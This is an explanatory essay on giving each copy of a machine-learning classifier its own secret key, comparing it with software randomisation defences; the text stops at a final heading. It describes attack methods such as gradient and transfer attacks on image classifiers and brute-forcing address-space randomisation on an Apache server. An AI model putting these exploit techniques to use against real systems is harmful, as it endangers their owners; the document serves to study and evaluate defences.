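# Defences that give each copy of a machine-learning model its own secret key, and why they are hard to evaluate

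## Why a maker might give every copy of a model its own secret

If a maker distributes identical copies of a machine-learning model, an attack that works on one copy works on all of them. A keyed defence gives each copy a different secret value, its key, so that an attack that works on one copy should fail on the others. The key may scramble the input before it reaches the model, alter the model's weights, or come from physical quirks of the chip. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Sitatapatra*, give the example of a firm that sells one range of security cameras to banks and a cheaper range to households, with the same image classifier in both. An attacker cannot experiment on the camera in a bank vault, but he can buy the home camera, find doctored images that fool it, and use them at the bank. In a similar example from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks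 by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, a malicious owner probes the model in his own autonomous vehicle, uses what he finds to alter a road sign, and waits for the victim to drive past.

Researchers have tried for a decade to build the alternative, a model that nobody can fool, and have not succeeded even on tiny pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 hardened image classifiers from the public leaderboard RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, correctly labels 93.6% of the untouched test images and 75.28% once an attacker has altered them slightly. The best ordinary model correctly labels 99.5% of the untouched images, so hardening lowers accuracy on normal inputs by about six points, and the hardened model still mislabels about a quarter of the attacked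 images.

Per-copy keys aim lower. The maker accepts that every copy has weak spots and tries to put them in different places.

### How an attack on one copy reaches another

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. A perturbation budget, written ε, limits the change. For images, ε is usually the most that any colour value of any pixel may change on a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The attacker of a classifier f starts from an image x with correct label y and looks for an x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i and f(x′) ≠ y.

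*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traces the effect of such small changes to addition. A toy classifier might multiply each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and sum the results, with a positive total meaning "cat" and a negative one "dog". If the budget is 8/255, about 0.031, an attacker who moves every number by the full budget in a random direction typically shifts the total by only about 0.017, because the changes mostly cancel. If he instead matches each direction to the sign of the weight, the changes all add up, and the total shifts by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96, which is 55 times as much. In general, the shift is εmn for a budget of ε and n inputs with average weight size m, so it grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays invisible. On GoogLeNet, a leading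 network in 2014, a change of 0.007 per value was enough to alter the label of a photograph.

Deep networks are not simple sums, but the gradient (the slope of the model's error with respect to each input number) plays the part of the weights. A gradient attack moves each number in the direction that raises the error. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

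x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)),

where L is the error. Stronger attacks take many small steps. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, reckon that 100 to 1,000 steps usually suffice at a budget of 8/255. All of this requires the model's weights.

A query attack uses only the model's answers. Against the toy classifier, an attacker who can see the total needs 3,073 queries to learn every sign, one for the original image and one for each number he nudges. The attack is slower when the model returns only a label, as is often the case. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual routine in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. The attacker finds a large change that flips the label, locates the border between the two labels by repeated halving, and then adjusts the direction of the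 change step by step until the border lies within the budget. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that this takes up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, and Carlini and colleagues considered more than 100,000 not unusual.

The bank robber doesn't need the vault camera's weights or outputs if his attack transfers, meaning that an adversarial example built on one model also fools another. If a second toy classifier agrees with the first on the sign of three quarters of its weights, the same perturbation pushes its total in the direction the robber wants at three quarters of the pixels and the opposite way at the rest. The net shift is 0.48, half the original. At 50% agreement the shift is zero. Real models that learned the same task from the same data agree far more than that. Shumailov and colleagues trained two networks of the same design from different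 random starting points, both to more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. One-step gradient examples built on one network with ε = 0.06 cut its accuracy to 4.6% and the other's to 22.7%, although the attack had not used the other network.

How well attacks transfer depends heavily on the method used. On the same pair of networks, one-step examples with changes of up to 0.02 left the twin at 50.2% accuracy. DeepFool, an attack that stops once it crosses the nearest border, left the twin at 88.2% with changes of at most about 0.02. Those are small networks from 2019, but the pattern holds in later work. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reran over a hundred transfer attacks under common conditions. With a budget of 16/255, a standard attack built on one network (ResNet-50) fooled that network 99.9% of the time, an older convolutional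 network 57.9%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different internal design, only 14.5%. A later gradient method raised the last two figures to 84.6% and 46.3%. A maker who tested only with the standard attack would therefore have underestimated the danger to the transformer by more than a factor of three.

Keyed copies also start from a worse position than the models in that comparison. Zhang and colleagues point out that copies of one product share their architecture and training data, so an attack carries over between them much more easily than between unrelated models. In the toy classifier, the key has to reduce the agreement between copies towards 50% while keeping them accurate on ordinary images, where they must still agree almost completely.

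### Three attackers

The maker draws a key k at random from a set of possible keys, called the key space, and f_k is the copy with that key. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the maker makes buyer i's copy from an original model and a secret seed kᵢ. The seeds must stay hidden from the buyers, and the maker can delete them once the copies exist, so there is no central list to steal.

Makers give each copy its own key mainly to defend against an attacker who has another copy. He builds an adversarial example on his own copy, f_j, and tries it on the victim's copy, f_k. Zhang and colleagues call this replication. They assume he can make about a million queries to his own copy but only one or a few to the victim's. He may also buy several copies under different names and combine what he learns from them, which *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) and Zhang and colleagues call collusion. *SPRINT* (2025),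 a keyed method for identifying which AI model generated an image, assumes an attacker who knows the whole scheme and builds stand-ins with keys he chooses, so he isn't limited to copies he can buy.

An attacker who can query the victim's own copy, however, can run a query attack on f_k directly, without knowing k. The Sitatapatra paper acknowledges that someone with access to a protected device can observe its inputs and outputs and construct adversarial examples by standard methods, though these should then fail on devices with other keys. The difficulty is in making enough queries. For a car, Zhang and colleagues note, he would have to start the vehicle, feed crafted inputs to its sensors and record what happens, perhaps 10,000 times. That is a real obstacle, but it comes from restricted physical access to the car and would exist even if the model had no secret key.

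An attacker who has the victim's key can rebuild f_k on his own computer and run a gradient attack on it as if there were no secret. He may have stolen the key or obtained it by key extraction, which means working out the secret, or a good enough substitute, from queries or from the device. *SPRINT* classes attacks with the true key as a compromise of the secret and claims no protection against them. This limit is fair, but it makes the paper's whole claim of protection depend on how hard extraction is.

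Papers differ in how they use the usual labels for these situations. White-box access most naturally means knowing everything about the model, grey-box access knowing everything but the secret, and black-box access only being able to query the model. But Liu and colleagues use grey-box for any partial knowledge. *The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that raises an alarm when a network's internal values leave a permitted range. It calls an attacker grey-box if he knows that the alarm exists but not which rule triggers it, and white-box if he feeds in inputs to discover the rule. Carlini and colleagues let a white-box test withhold a small key. So the attacker in a "white-box" result may or may not have had the key, and the only way to find out is to read the paper's threat model, its statement of what the attacker knows and can do.

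### What may stay secret

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. All copies share one design, which many employees know, and any customer can take a device apart. If security depends on keeping the design secret, one leak exposes every copy and the maker has to invent a new design. If each copy has its own key instead, a leaked key should expose only that copy, and the maker can draw another. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and say that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even if he can only send queries. An attacker who uses that knowledge to tailor his attack to the defence is called an adaptive attacker.

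A defence that relies on a hidden design can weaken once attackers learn the design. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) studies attackers who classify images from the power consumption of the chip that processes them, and tests a defence that perturbs the data by a fixed rule. At its strongest setting, the defence held one attack model to 45.5% accuracy when the attackers had trained without knowledge of the rule. When they trained on perturbed data, the same model reached 56.5%, and every other model tested also improved. The paper calls a fixed, public rule obfuscation and claims no security against adaptive attackers. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) follows Kerckhoffs's principle and assumes an attacker who knows the classifier and every component of the detector beside it, and lacks only one fixed string of secret bits.

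Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a legitimate secret. It must be easy to replace, with an efficient way to generate a new one after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. Their counterexample is a defence that adds one fixed random vector to the model's output. Suppose the plain model gives three classes the scores (2.0, 0.5, 0.1) and the protected copy returns (2.3, 0.4, 0.6). Subtracting the first set of scores from the second reveals the secret vector, (0.3, −0.1, 0.5), after a single query. Even while the vector is secret, it does little to stop an attack, because adding a constant to the scores does not change their gradients.

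Replacing a key costs more for a neural network than for a cipher if the key takes effect during training, because the model must be retrained. For the camera maker, Shumailov and colleagues suggest a separate key for each bank and perhaps several dozen families of home cameras, each family with its own key. They consider it impractical to give a separate key to every unit that sells for a few dollars. Their scheme still stops a burglar from using a home camera to develop an attack on the bank's cameras, but households with cameras from the same family share a key. Zhang and colleagues avoid the cost of retraining by modifying a finished model.

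Taken literally, the requirement that queries reveal nothing is too strict for any keyed copy. Two copies protect their owners from each other only if they answer some inputs differently, and anyone who queries such an input learns something about the key. A cipher's output also depends on its key, but ciphers are safe because nobody can feasibly compute the key from the output. The safety of a keyed classifier likewise depends on how many queries and how much computation it takes to extract the key, and on whether the attacker needs the exact key at all.

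### A fixed key and fresh randomness

Carlini and colleagues also accept randomness that the model draws afresh for each query, as long as the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. Such randomness fails differently from a key that stays with a device for life. If keys are fixed, an adversarial example that works for one in ten values of the secret fools about one device in ten, and repeating it on the others doesn't help. With fresh randomness, the same example fools every device about one time in ten, so ten tries give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one success. But each query to a device with a fixed key can give him more evidence about the same secret, whereas a fresh draw is no longer in use by the time he learns it. For this reason, the power-consumption study predicts that a new secret pattern for each input would hold up better than its fixed rule. Fresh randomness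 does not make copies differ, however, so an attacker who owns the home camera can rehearse on it before attacking the vault camera, which draws from the same distribution.

Averaging over keys threatens both arrangements. The attacker samples many possible keys and builds one adversarial example that works on average across them, hoping it will also work for the key he does not know. Carlini and colleagues warn that a moderate number of samples is often enough, even when the number of possible keys is astronomically large. The size of the key space is therefore a poor measure of the defence's strength.

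All this makes test results hard to interpret. Suppose a keyed copy still labels 80% of attacked images correctly when the attacker lacks the key. If that figure is 78% when the attacker has the key, the model itself is robust and the key adds almost nothing. If it drops to 5%, nearly all the protection depends on keeping the key secret. The secrecy gap is the difference in the best attack's success rate with and without the key, here 2 or 75 percentage points. But testers can measure only the best attack anyone has tried, so the 80% may mean that the key works or just that the attack works badly against an unknown key.

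## What computer security learned from making copies of software differ

Software makers shipped identical copies long before anyone sold a smart camera. In 1997 security researchers proposed making the copies differ, and within ten years others had broken several of the defences that followed. The case for diversity rests on three premises:

1. An attack relies on details of a program, such as where a function sits in memory, that legitimate users never notice.
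2. A maker can vary those details from machine to machine automatically and cheaply.
3. An attacker cannot cheaply find out the details of a particular machine, or write an attack that works without them.

If all three conditions hold, an attack that compromises one machine fails on the rest, and the attacker has to repeat the work for each new target.

In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) argued that if copies of software differed, most intruders would give up on ordinary machines. Only sites with valuable information would be worth the effort, and those sites could afford stronger protection. Their rule was to randomize whatever a programming language leaves arbitrary.

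Forrest and colleagues tried this against the buffer overflow, a common attack in which a program copies an input into a fixed-size area of memory, the buffer, without checking the input's length. The excess spills into neighbouring memory and can overwrite the return address, which determines where the program continues when the current function ends. An attacker can use this to control what the program does next, but he has to know how far the return address lies from the start of the buffer. The researchers altered a compiler so that it added a random amount of padding, between 8 and 64 bytes, to each sizeable block of temporary storage. A published exploit against a Linux printing program stopped working, and the two programs they timed ran about as fast as before.

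However, the exploit's writer had not known about the padding. Each block had only eight possible paddings, so an adaptive attacker might have tried them all. Forrest and colleagues also said that diversity does not protect against mistakes in a program's logic. For example, a program that shows files to the wrong person will do so wherever its code sits in memory.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) extended the argument from single programs to the whole market. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and worms spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Backup machines protect against random faults, but not against a worm that exploits a flaw they all share. The report called for competing operating systems, but not everyone accepted its diagnosis. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*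 (Geer, 2003), Geer and Dave Aucsmith debated whether software monocultures exist and what they portend. Geer lost his job as a chief technology officer after co-writing the report, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). When Microsoft announced in 2006 that it would add randomisation to Windows Vista, he felt a sense of "total vindication". But Microsoft had adopted the automatic, low-effort kind of diversity that Forrest and colleagues proposed, which left all the machines running Windows.

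### Guessing an address

The best-known defence of this kind is address-space randomisation. Many overflow attacks redirect a program to code already in memory, usually in libc, the standard C library. Libc includes the function system(), which runs any command, but the attacker needs its address to use it. Under address-space randomisation, the operating system shifts the program's main memory areas by random offsets each time the program starts, and those offsets act as the key.

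Shacham, Page and colleagues attacked PaX, a Linux version of the defence, on a machine running the Apache web server (*On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, 2004). The machine used 32-bit addresses, but PaX could randomise only 16 of those bits for the library, which left 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible offsets.

The attack overflowed a buffer repeatedly, each time with a different guess at the address of usleep(), a library function that pauses a program. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the request and closed the connection at once, and Apache then started a new process with the library at the same offset. The right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Because the whole library moves as one block, the attacker could then work out the address of system() and use one more request to run commands on the server. The search takes 32,768 guesses on average. In ten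 trials, it took between 29 and 810 seconds, with a mean of 216.

Shacham and colleagues tested the attack under favourable conditions. They put the flaw into Apache themselves, copying a real one from an Oracle add-on, and ran the attack between two computers on a fast local network. A slower connection would lengthen the attack without changing the number of guesses.

PaX also shifted the stack, where a program keeps temporary data, by 24 random bits, so a conventional attack had to guess 40 bits in all. Shacham and colleagues noticed that the program left a pointer to their data on the stack. By using that pointer, they avoided needing a stack address and had to guess only the other 16 bits. A defender who counted all 40 bits would have overestimated the search by a factor of about 16 million.

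Thousands of crashes in a few minutes are easy to notice but harder to respond to. If the server shuts down after a single crash, anyone who can crash it can take it offline. If it shuts down after ten crashes in a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute and finish in about two and a half days on average.

A larger key does stop this attack. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits available for randomisation. The average search would then take about 115 years at the speed of their experiment. But an attacker who has a second flaw that reveals an address doesn't need to search. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) describes one such flaw, in which a program prints past the end of a text string and includes whatever is next to it in memory, which may be an address.

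### Guessing a key piece by piece

Instruction-set randomisation protects against attackers who inject their own code. The computer stores a program's instructions scrambled with a secret key and unscrambles each one just before running it. The usual scrambling method, XOR, flips the bits of an instruction wherever the key has a 1, and flipping them again restores the original. Injected code was never scrambled with the key, so unscrambling turns it into gibberish and the program usually crashes.

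One design repeated a four-byte key through the whole program. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a key of b bytes has 256ᵇ, and an attacker who must guess it whole may need

256 × 256 × 256 × 256 = 4,294,967,296 attempts.

If he can tell when a single byte is right, he settles the first byte before moving on to the second, and needs at most

256 + 256 + 256 + 256 = 1,024 attempts.

Each extra byte multiplies the maximum number of guesses by 256 if an attacker must guess the whole key at once, but adds only 256 if the attacker can confirm each byte separately. For a 100-byte key, the maximum is a 241-digit number in the first case and 25,600 in the second. The toy classifier was similarly weak because an attacker who saw the total could learn its signs one at a time.

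Sovarel, Evans and Paul, in *Where's the FEEB?* (2005), got this feedback from a server by injecting a one-byte "return" instruction scrambled with a guessed key byte. If the guess was right, the function returned and the server sent its usual closing message before anything went wrong. A wrong guess usually crashed the process first. For servers that crash either way, they used a two-byte instruction that jumps back to itself, so that a right guess leaves the connection hanging. This version has to find the first two bytes together, which raises the maximum for a four-byte key to 2¹⁶ + 2 × 256, or 66,048 attempts.

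Some designs used keys as long as the program itself, but an attacker still didn't need the whole key. Sovarel and colleagues wrote a 98-byte program that loads a longer attack into a small region of memory and runs it there in pieces. About 100 key bytes were enough for this, and they obtained them in just over six minutes with the jump method and in under two minutes with the return method.

These figures come from a target that the researchers made easier to attack. They wrote the vulnerable server themselves and switched off address-space randomisation. They also modified RISE, the version of the defence they tested, because the original was not vulnerable to their attack. It gave each new process fresh key bytes for the memory under attack, so a byte learned from one process was useless against the next. The experiment shows that a very long key can fail quickly if it stays the same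 and an attacker can learn it piece by piece, but it does not show that every version of instruction-set randomisation has this weakness.

A defender can try to make partial guesses uninformative. Sovarel and colleagues suggest replacing XOR with a modern block cipher, though this might slow programs down too much. Evans and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of randomisation. If the attacker has to get both a 24-bit address and an 8-bit piece of the instruction key right before seeing any difference, the possibilities multiply again, to 2³². The combination adds nothing against attacks that reuse existing code, since those don't depend on the instruction key.

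### When it helps to change the key

If a fixed key eventually leaks, defenders can keep changing it, but Shacham and colleagues calculated that this at most doubles the work of an attacker who simply guesses. With a fixed key of n bits, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts on average. If the key changes after every attempt, he can't rule anything out and needs 2ⁿ, the same as for a fixed key one bit longer.

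Evans and colleagues extended the analysis to five kinds of attack:

| What the attacker does | What changing the key achieves |
|---|---|
| Uses a flaw that the key does not affect | Nothing |
| Gets the program to apply its own key to his data | Nothing |
| Tries many keys, or builds an attack that works for many keys | At most doubles the expected time |
| Learns the key from a probe and then attacks | Helps if the key changes between the two steps |
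| Learns the key piece by piece | Can help a great deal |

How much it helps in the last case depends on how often the key changes. An attacker who guesses a fixed four-byte key one byte at a time needs 514 attempts on average. If the key changes after every 100 attempts, he has to find all four bytes within one such window. He succeeds in about one window in 1,100, so he needs about 110,000 attempts on average, which takes 12 minutes at the 150 or so attempts per second in the Apache experiment. If the key changes after every four attempts, he has to guess each byte correctly the first time, and the average rises to about 17 billion attempts.

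Changing instruction keys often is practical because they need no retraining. Evans and colleagues cite a system that replaces them every tenth of a second and slows programs by 14% on average.

### Two variants and no secret

*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a defence that needs no secret. A server runs two variants of a program side by side and sends every input to both. All valid memory addresses begin with a 0 in one variant and with a 1 in the other. Ordinary requests produce the same behaviour in both, but an attack that supplies a complete address has to choose a first bit, which makes the address invalid in one of them. That variant crashes, and a monitor stops the other before any output leaves the machine. Such an attack fails even if the attacker knows everything about both variants, because no address is valid in both.

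A second version puts a tag in front of every instruction and uses a different tag for each variant, so injected code cannot carry the right tag for both. An attack that uses only relative positions in memory still gets past the split addresses, and one that injects no code gets past the tags. Running everything twice also cut the throughput of a fully loaded Apache server, to 52% of normal with the split addresses and 37% with the tags.

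The guarantee also depends on the variants agreeing on all normal inputs. Cox and colleagues ran their first prototype on two separate computers, where even a time stamp on a web page could set off a false alarm. They solved most of this by running both variants on one machine and giving them identical answers from the operating system. No similar fix exists for two image classifiers that have learned slightly different things. If each is 93% accurate, they may disagree on up to 14% of ordinary images. The classifiers also have nothing like the first bit of an address to ensure that an image which fools one of them will fail on the other.

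### Secret keys and secret designs

Forrest and colleagues expected readers to object that random variation is "security through obscurity", the discredited habit of relying on a hidden design. They replied that all security depends on keeping something hidden, even if only a password or a private key, and that randomisation creates new secrets like these automatically. The reply works if the design can be public. Shacham and colleagues knew exactly how PaX worked, but they were able to break in because its secret was only 16 bits long.

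Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the intuition that hiding the design as well adds security is technically correct. If a maker builds in the best available protections and also keeps the design private, attackers may have a harder time because they first have to work out what they are facing.

Hall and colleagues give two reasons why security researchers still distrust keeping a design secret. First, makers who rely on secrecy as their main protection get a false sense of security. Second, a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and secrecy keeps out the people who would have found and reported it. It also keeps other designers from learning to avoid the same mistake. Openness doesn't guarantee these benefits, though. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open code is safer only if people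 study it and the developers fix what they find.

This is a good argument for publishing the design of a keyed model, even though keeping it secret might slow some attackers at first. Without the design, outsiders cannot try the equivalent of Shacham and colleagues' shortcut, and the maker may go on believing that an attacker must guess 40 bits when 16 are enough.

### Exact values and approximate directions

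Experience with software probably makes secrets look stronger than they would be in a model. A memory exploit usually needs an exact value, and an attacker who redirects a program to slightly the wrong address normally gets a crash and no partial success. Evans and colleagues describe one way to loosen this requirement, the NOP sled, which is a run of instructions that do nothing, placed in front of the attack code so that a jump to any of them leads into it. A sled of 127 one-byte instructions gives the attacker 128 acceptable addresses and removes up to 7 bits from the search. But the attacker has to build the sled, and the program still has to jump to one of those addresses.

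An adversarial example may need only a roughly correct direction. Suppose the toy classifier gives an image a total of +0.2 and so labels it "cat". An attacker who knew all 3,072 signs could shift the total by 0.96. If he knows just 640 and leaves the other pixels alone, he can shift it by 0.2, which is enough to reach the border. Each sign he learns lets him move the total a little further, whereas knowing 15 of the 16 bits of a PaX offset still leaves him to guess between two addresses, and the wrong one crashes the server. His failures are also harder to notice, since an image that doesn't fool the model just gets its correct label.

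The maker of a model also has less freedom to vary the copies than the maker of a program. A program works equally well wherever its functions sit in memory, so its maker can place them at random. In a classifier, the weights that an attacker exploits are the same ones that it uses to classify correctly, and two accurate copies will tend to have similar weights. An attack built on one copy can therefore remain largely effective against another without the attacker guessing any part of the key, however long the key is.

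## How much protection a hidden key can give in principle

A secret key protects a model to the extent that an attacker does worse without it. For a single image, this depends on which perturbations fool which copies. For each perturbation d within the budget, let S(k, d) be 1 if adding d to the image makes the copy f_k misclassify it, and 0 otherwise.

An attacker who knows the key can choose the best perturbation for that copy. Averaged over the keys that the maker might have drawn, his success rate is

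E_k[max_d S(k, d)].

An attacker who knows only how the maker draws keys must settle on one perturbation without knowing which copy he faces. The best success rate he can reach is

max_d E_k[S(k, d)].

The secrecy gap is the difference between these two rates, averaged over images. It cannot be negative, because an attacker who has the key can always ignore it. More formally, for any perturbation d\* and every key k, max_d S(k, d) is at least S(k, d\*), so the average of max_d S(k, d) over keys is at least the average of S(k, d\*). This includes the d\* that the attacker without the key would choose.

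Sometimes the attacker knows neither the key nor the distribution it was drawn from. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, the secret is a string of bits, and the attacker doesn't know how often the maker chose a 1, so he averages over several possible frequencies.

Suppose there are two equally likely keys and two perturbations, each of which fools a different copy. An attacker with the key always succeeds, and one without it succeeds half the time, so the gap is 50 percentage points. If a third perturbation fools both copies on 80% of images and only one of them on the other 20%, it fools a randomly chosen copy 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the time. The gap then falls to 10 points, even though each copy can still be fooled by a perturbation that doesn't fool the other.

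### Many keys and few differences

With M equally likely keys, an attacker can always pick one at random and attack as if it were the right one. He then succeeds at least 1/M as often as he would with the true key. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) proves a general version of this limit. If an attacker with the key succeeds against each of M copies at the same rate η, his success rate without the key lies between η/M and η, and M and η alone can't narrow that range. The number of keys therefore limits how much protection hiding the key can add, but doesn't guarantee any. For a thousand copies and a rate of 80%, the attacker's success rate without the key could be anywhere from 0.08% to 80%.

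One keyed defence shuffles the pixels of every image into a secret order before the model sees them. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784! possible orders, a number with 1,931 digits. Suppose the maker trains copies of the toy classifier, a weighted sum of the pixels, each on images shuffled with its own key. Every copy learns the same weights in a different order. Each copy's weights are rearranged in the same way as its pixels, so all the copies give the same total for the same original image. An attacker who alters the image before the shuffling therefore doesn't need the key, and the secrecy gap is zero. Networks that process neighbouring pixels together do not cancel the shuffle in this way, so their secrecy gap has to be measured.

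Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, study the secrecy gap as the "matching penny gap". For each input, this is the share of classifiers that an attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single perturbation could fool. They give two examples with infinitely many classifiers and opposite results.

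In one example, the image is a point, and the attacker can move it anywhere within a circle around it. Each classifier has a straight border that just touches the circle at a different place. The attacker can reach any one border by moving straight towards it, but no single move reaches two, so the gap is 100 points. In the other example, the borders are parallel. A move that crosses the farthest border within reach also crosses all the nearer ones, so the gap is zero.

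The 100-point gap depends on the borders lying exactly at the limit of the budget. If they lie at half that distance, a full-budget move in any direction crosses every border whose direction is within 60 degrees of it, which is a third of them. An image has thousands of dimensions instead of two, and random directions in that many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so a single move would cross hardly any borders except the one the attacker aimed at. This leaves plenty of room for copies to have different weak spots, but a maker cannot place borders at random and still have accurate copies.

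### Feedback from the victim's copy

Both formulas describe an attacker who gets one attempt and no feedback. With two keys and two perturbations, one query to the victim's copy is enough for the attacker to find a perturbation that works. He tries one, and if it fails, he knows that the other will work.

More generally, let O be whatever he has observed before the attack that counts. His success rate becomes

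E_O[max_d E_k[S(k, d) | O]],

which lies between the rates with and without the key. Each useful answer rules out some keys and makes the remaining copies more alike.

A huge key space adds little protection. If a classifier returns one of ten labels, each answer splits the remaining keys into at most ten groups. To be certain of identifying one of 784! orders, the attacker needs at least 1,931 queries. The real number may be far higher, but this minimum is well below the tens of thousands of queries that an ordinary label-only attack can take without learning the key. The attacker can also stop before finding the exact key, once a single perturbation works for most of the remaining keys.

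### Attack and defence as a game

Most of the theory concerns a defender who picks a classifier at random for each input, not a device with a fixed key. The two are equivalent for an attacker who has one attempt and no feedback, so in that case the results also apply to a fixed key.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treated two-class problems as a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker. The attacker is penalised either for each input altered or for the size of the changes. They proved that the game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises, because whatever classifier the defender chooses, a different one would better resist the best attack on the original.

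An attack that must work on every classifier is therefore always weaker than one tailored to a known classifier. This supports the idea behind a hidden key, but the theorem gives no minimum for the difference. It also assumes the defender can choose any continuous classifier, while a maker's copies closely resemble one another.

Pinot and colleagues also proved that, against this attacker, some mixture of two classifiers beats any single one. They find the best attack on the original classifier, build a second classifier that resists it, and use each with a suitable probability. In their example, an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points, and retraining it on attacked inputs reduces this to seven. With an equal mixture, two of the old attacks still always work, the other six work half the time, and three new attacks also work half the time. The expected number of successes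 is 2 + 3 + 1.5, or 6.5.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) removes the penalty and lets the attacker randomise as well. In its example, half the data points are at 0 on a line and are labelled "minus". The rest are split equally between −1 and +1 and are labelled "plus". The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier outputs "plus" only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of +½.

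Each classifier gets a quarter of the points wrong even without an attack. If the attacker knows which classifier he faces, he can make it get every point wrong. If the defender chooses between the two with a secret coin toss, the attacker can still cause errors on all the points at −1 and +1 by moving them to 0, where both classifiers output "minus". But he has to move the points at 0 either left or right, and each direction fools only one classifier. The error rate drops from 100% to 75%, so the secrecy gap is 25 points.

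Meunier and colleagues proved that when both sides can randomise, it makes no difference which side reveals its strategy first. In the example, an attacker who tosses his own coin for each point at 0 still causes 75% errors, whatever odds the defender uses. A maker who draws keys in the best possible way therefore loses nothing by publishing how he draws them, because the right random attack would do just as well without that information. This is a mathematical argument for Kerckhoffs's principle, but the guarantee doesn't cover a maker who draws keys in a less than ideal way.

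### A gap does not mean a better defence

A maker also has to compare the keyed copies with the best model he could ship without any secret. The 2023 study by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved the relation

success without the key = average success with the key − secrecy gap.

Suppose an attacker succeeds against the best ordinary model 50% of the time. Adding keys weakens the copies, so an attacker with the key succeeds 75% of the time. An attacker without the key succeeds 55% of the time, which is a secrecy gap of 20 points. Keeping the key secret therefore lowers the attacker's success rate, but the maker would have had better protection by giving everyone the ordinary model and publishing all its details.

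For two classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when mixing helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the attacker's success rates against each classifier when he knows which one he faces. Let p be the share of inputs on which he can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. An equal mixture has a success rate of

½(η₁ + η₂ − p),

and it beats the better classifier only if p is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. With rates of 50% and 60%, a p of 6% gives 52%, which is worse than using the better classifier alone. A p of 20% gives 45%. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that p is very hard to make large in practice, because attacks transfer.

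They also trained mixtures to be as robust as possible. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a single hardened network (ResNet-18) labelled 48.7% of attacked images correctly, and a mixture of four reached 52.1%. Four networks hardened separately from different random starting points did almost as well, at 51.4%. In theory, a mixture of four networks, each as robust as the single one, could have an error rate as low as about 13%, but the trained mixture's error rate stayed near 48%. The formulas hold for networks of any size, but these figures come from small networks from 2023 and are a poor guide to current models.

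### When averaging makes an attack look weak

Pinot and colleagues had reported a much larger benefit from mixing. Their mixture of two networks labelled 55% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 42% for a single hardened network. Their attack followed the gradient of the two networks' average error. That average can rise without either network changing its answer, so this may not be the right test for an attacker who doesn't know which network he faces.

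Suppose half the copies use one classifier and half use another. The two classifiers have straight decision boundaries at right angles to each other, each 0.8 of the perturbation budget away from the image. A perturbation aimed straight at one boundary crosses it and fools half the copies. The averaged attack moves diagonally between the two directions, so it gets only 0.71 of the budget closer to each boundary and fools neither classifier.

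Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, identified this flaw and built an attack that avoids it. The attack goes through the classifiers one at a time, changing the perturbation just enough to fool each one, and keeps a change only if the average accuracy does not rise. They proved that the attack finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists for mixtures of linear two-class classifiers that all label the image correctly.

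They rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' defence with a small network, ResNet-20. Under the averaged attack, the mixture kept 61.1% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for a single hardened network. The new attack reduced the mixture's accuracy to 40.7%, making it less accurate than the single network. The same reversal occurred with all five network designs they tried.

Another of their tests, which bears directly on keyed copies, used three networks whose makers had trained them to have different weaknesses. Each network labelled about 87% of images correctly when the attack came from one of the others, which suggests they shared few weaknesses. The averaged attack reduced the accuracy of an equal mixture of the three to 43.4%, while the new attack reduced it to 14.9%. Accuracy could not fall below zero even if the attacker knew which network he faced, so the secrecy gap was at most 15 points. An attack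 built on one copy may miss the others because it was not designed to fool them. A low transfer rate between pairs of copies therefore does not rule out a perturbation that fools nearly all of them.

### When one public model would do as well

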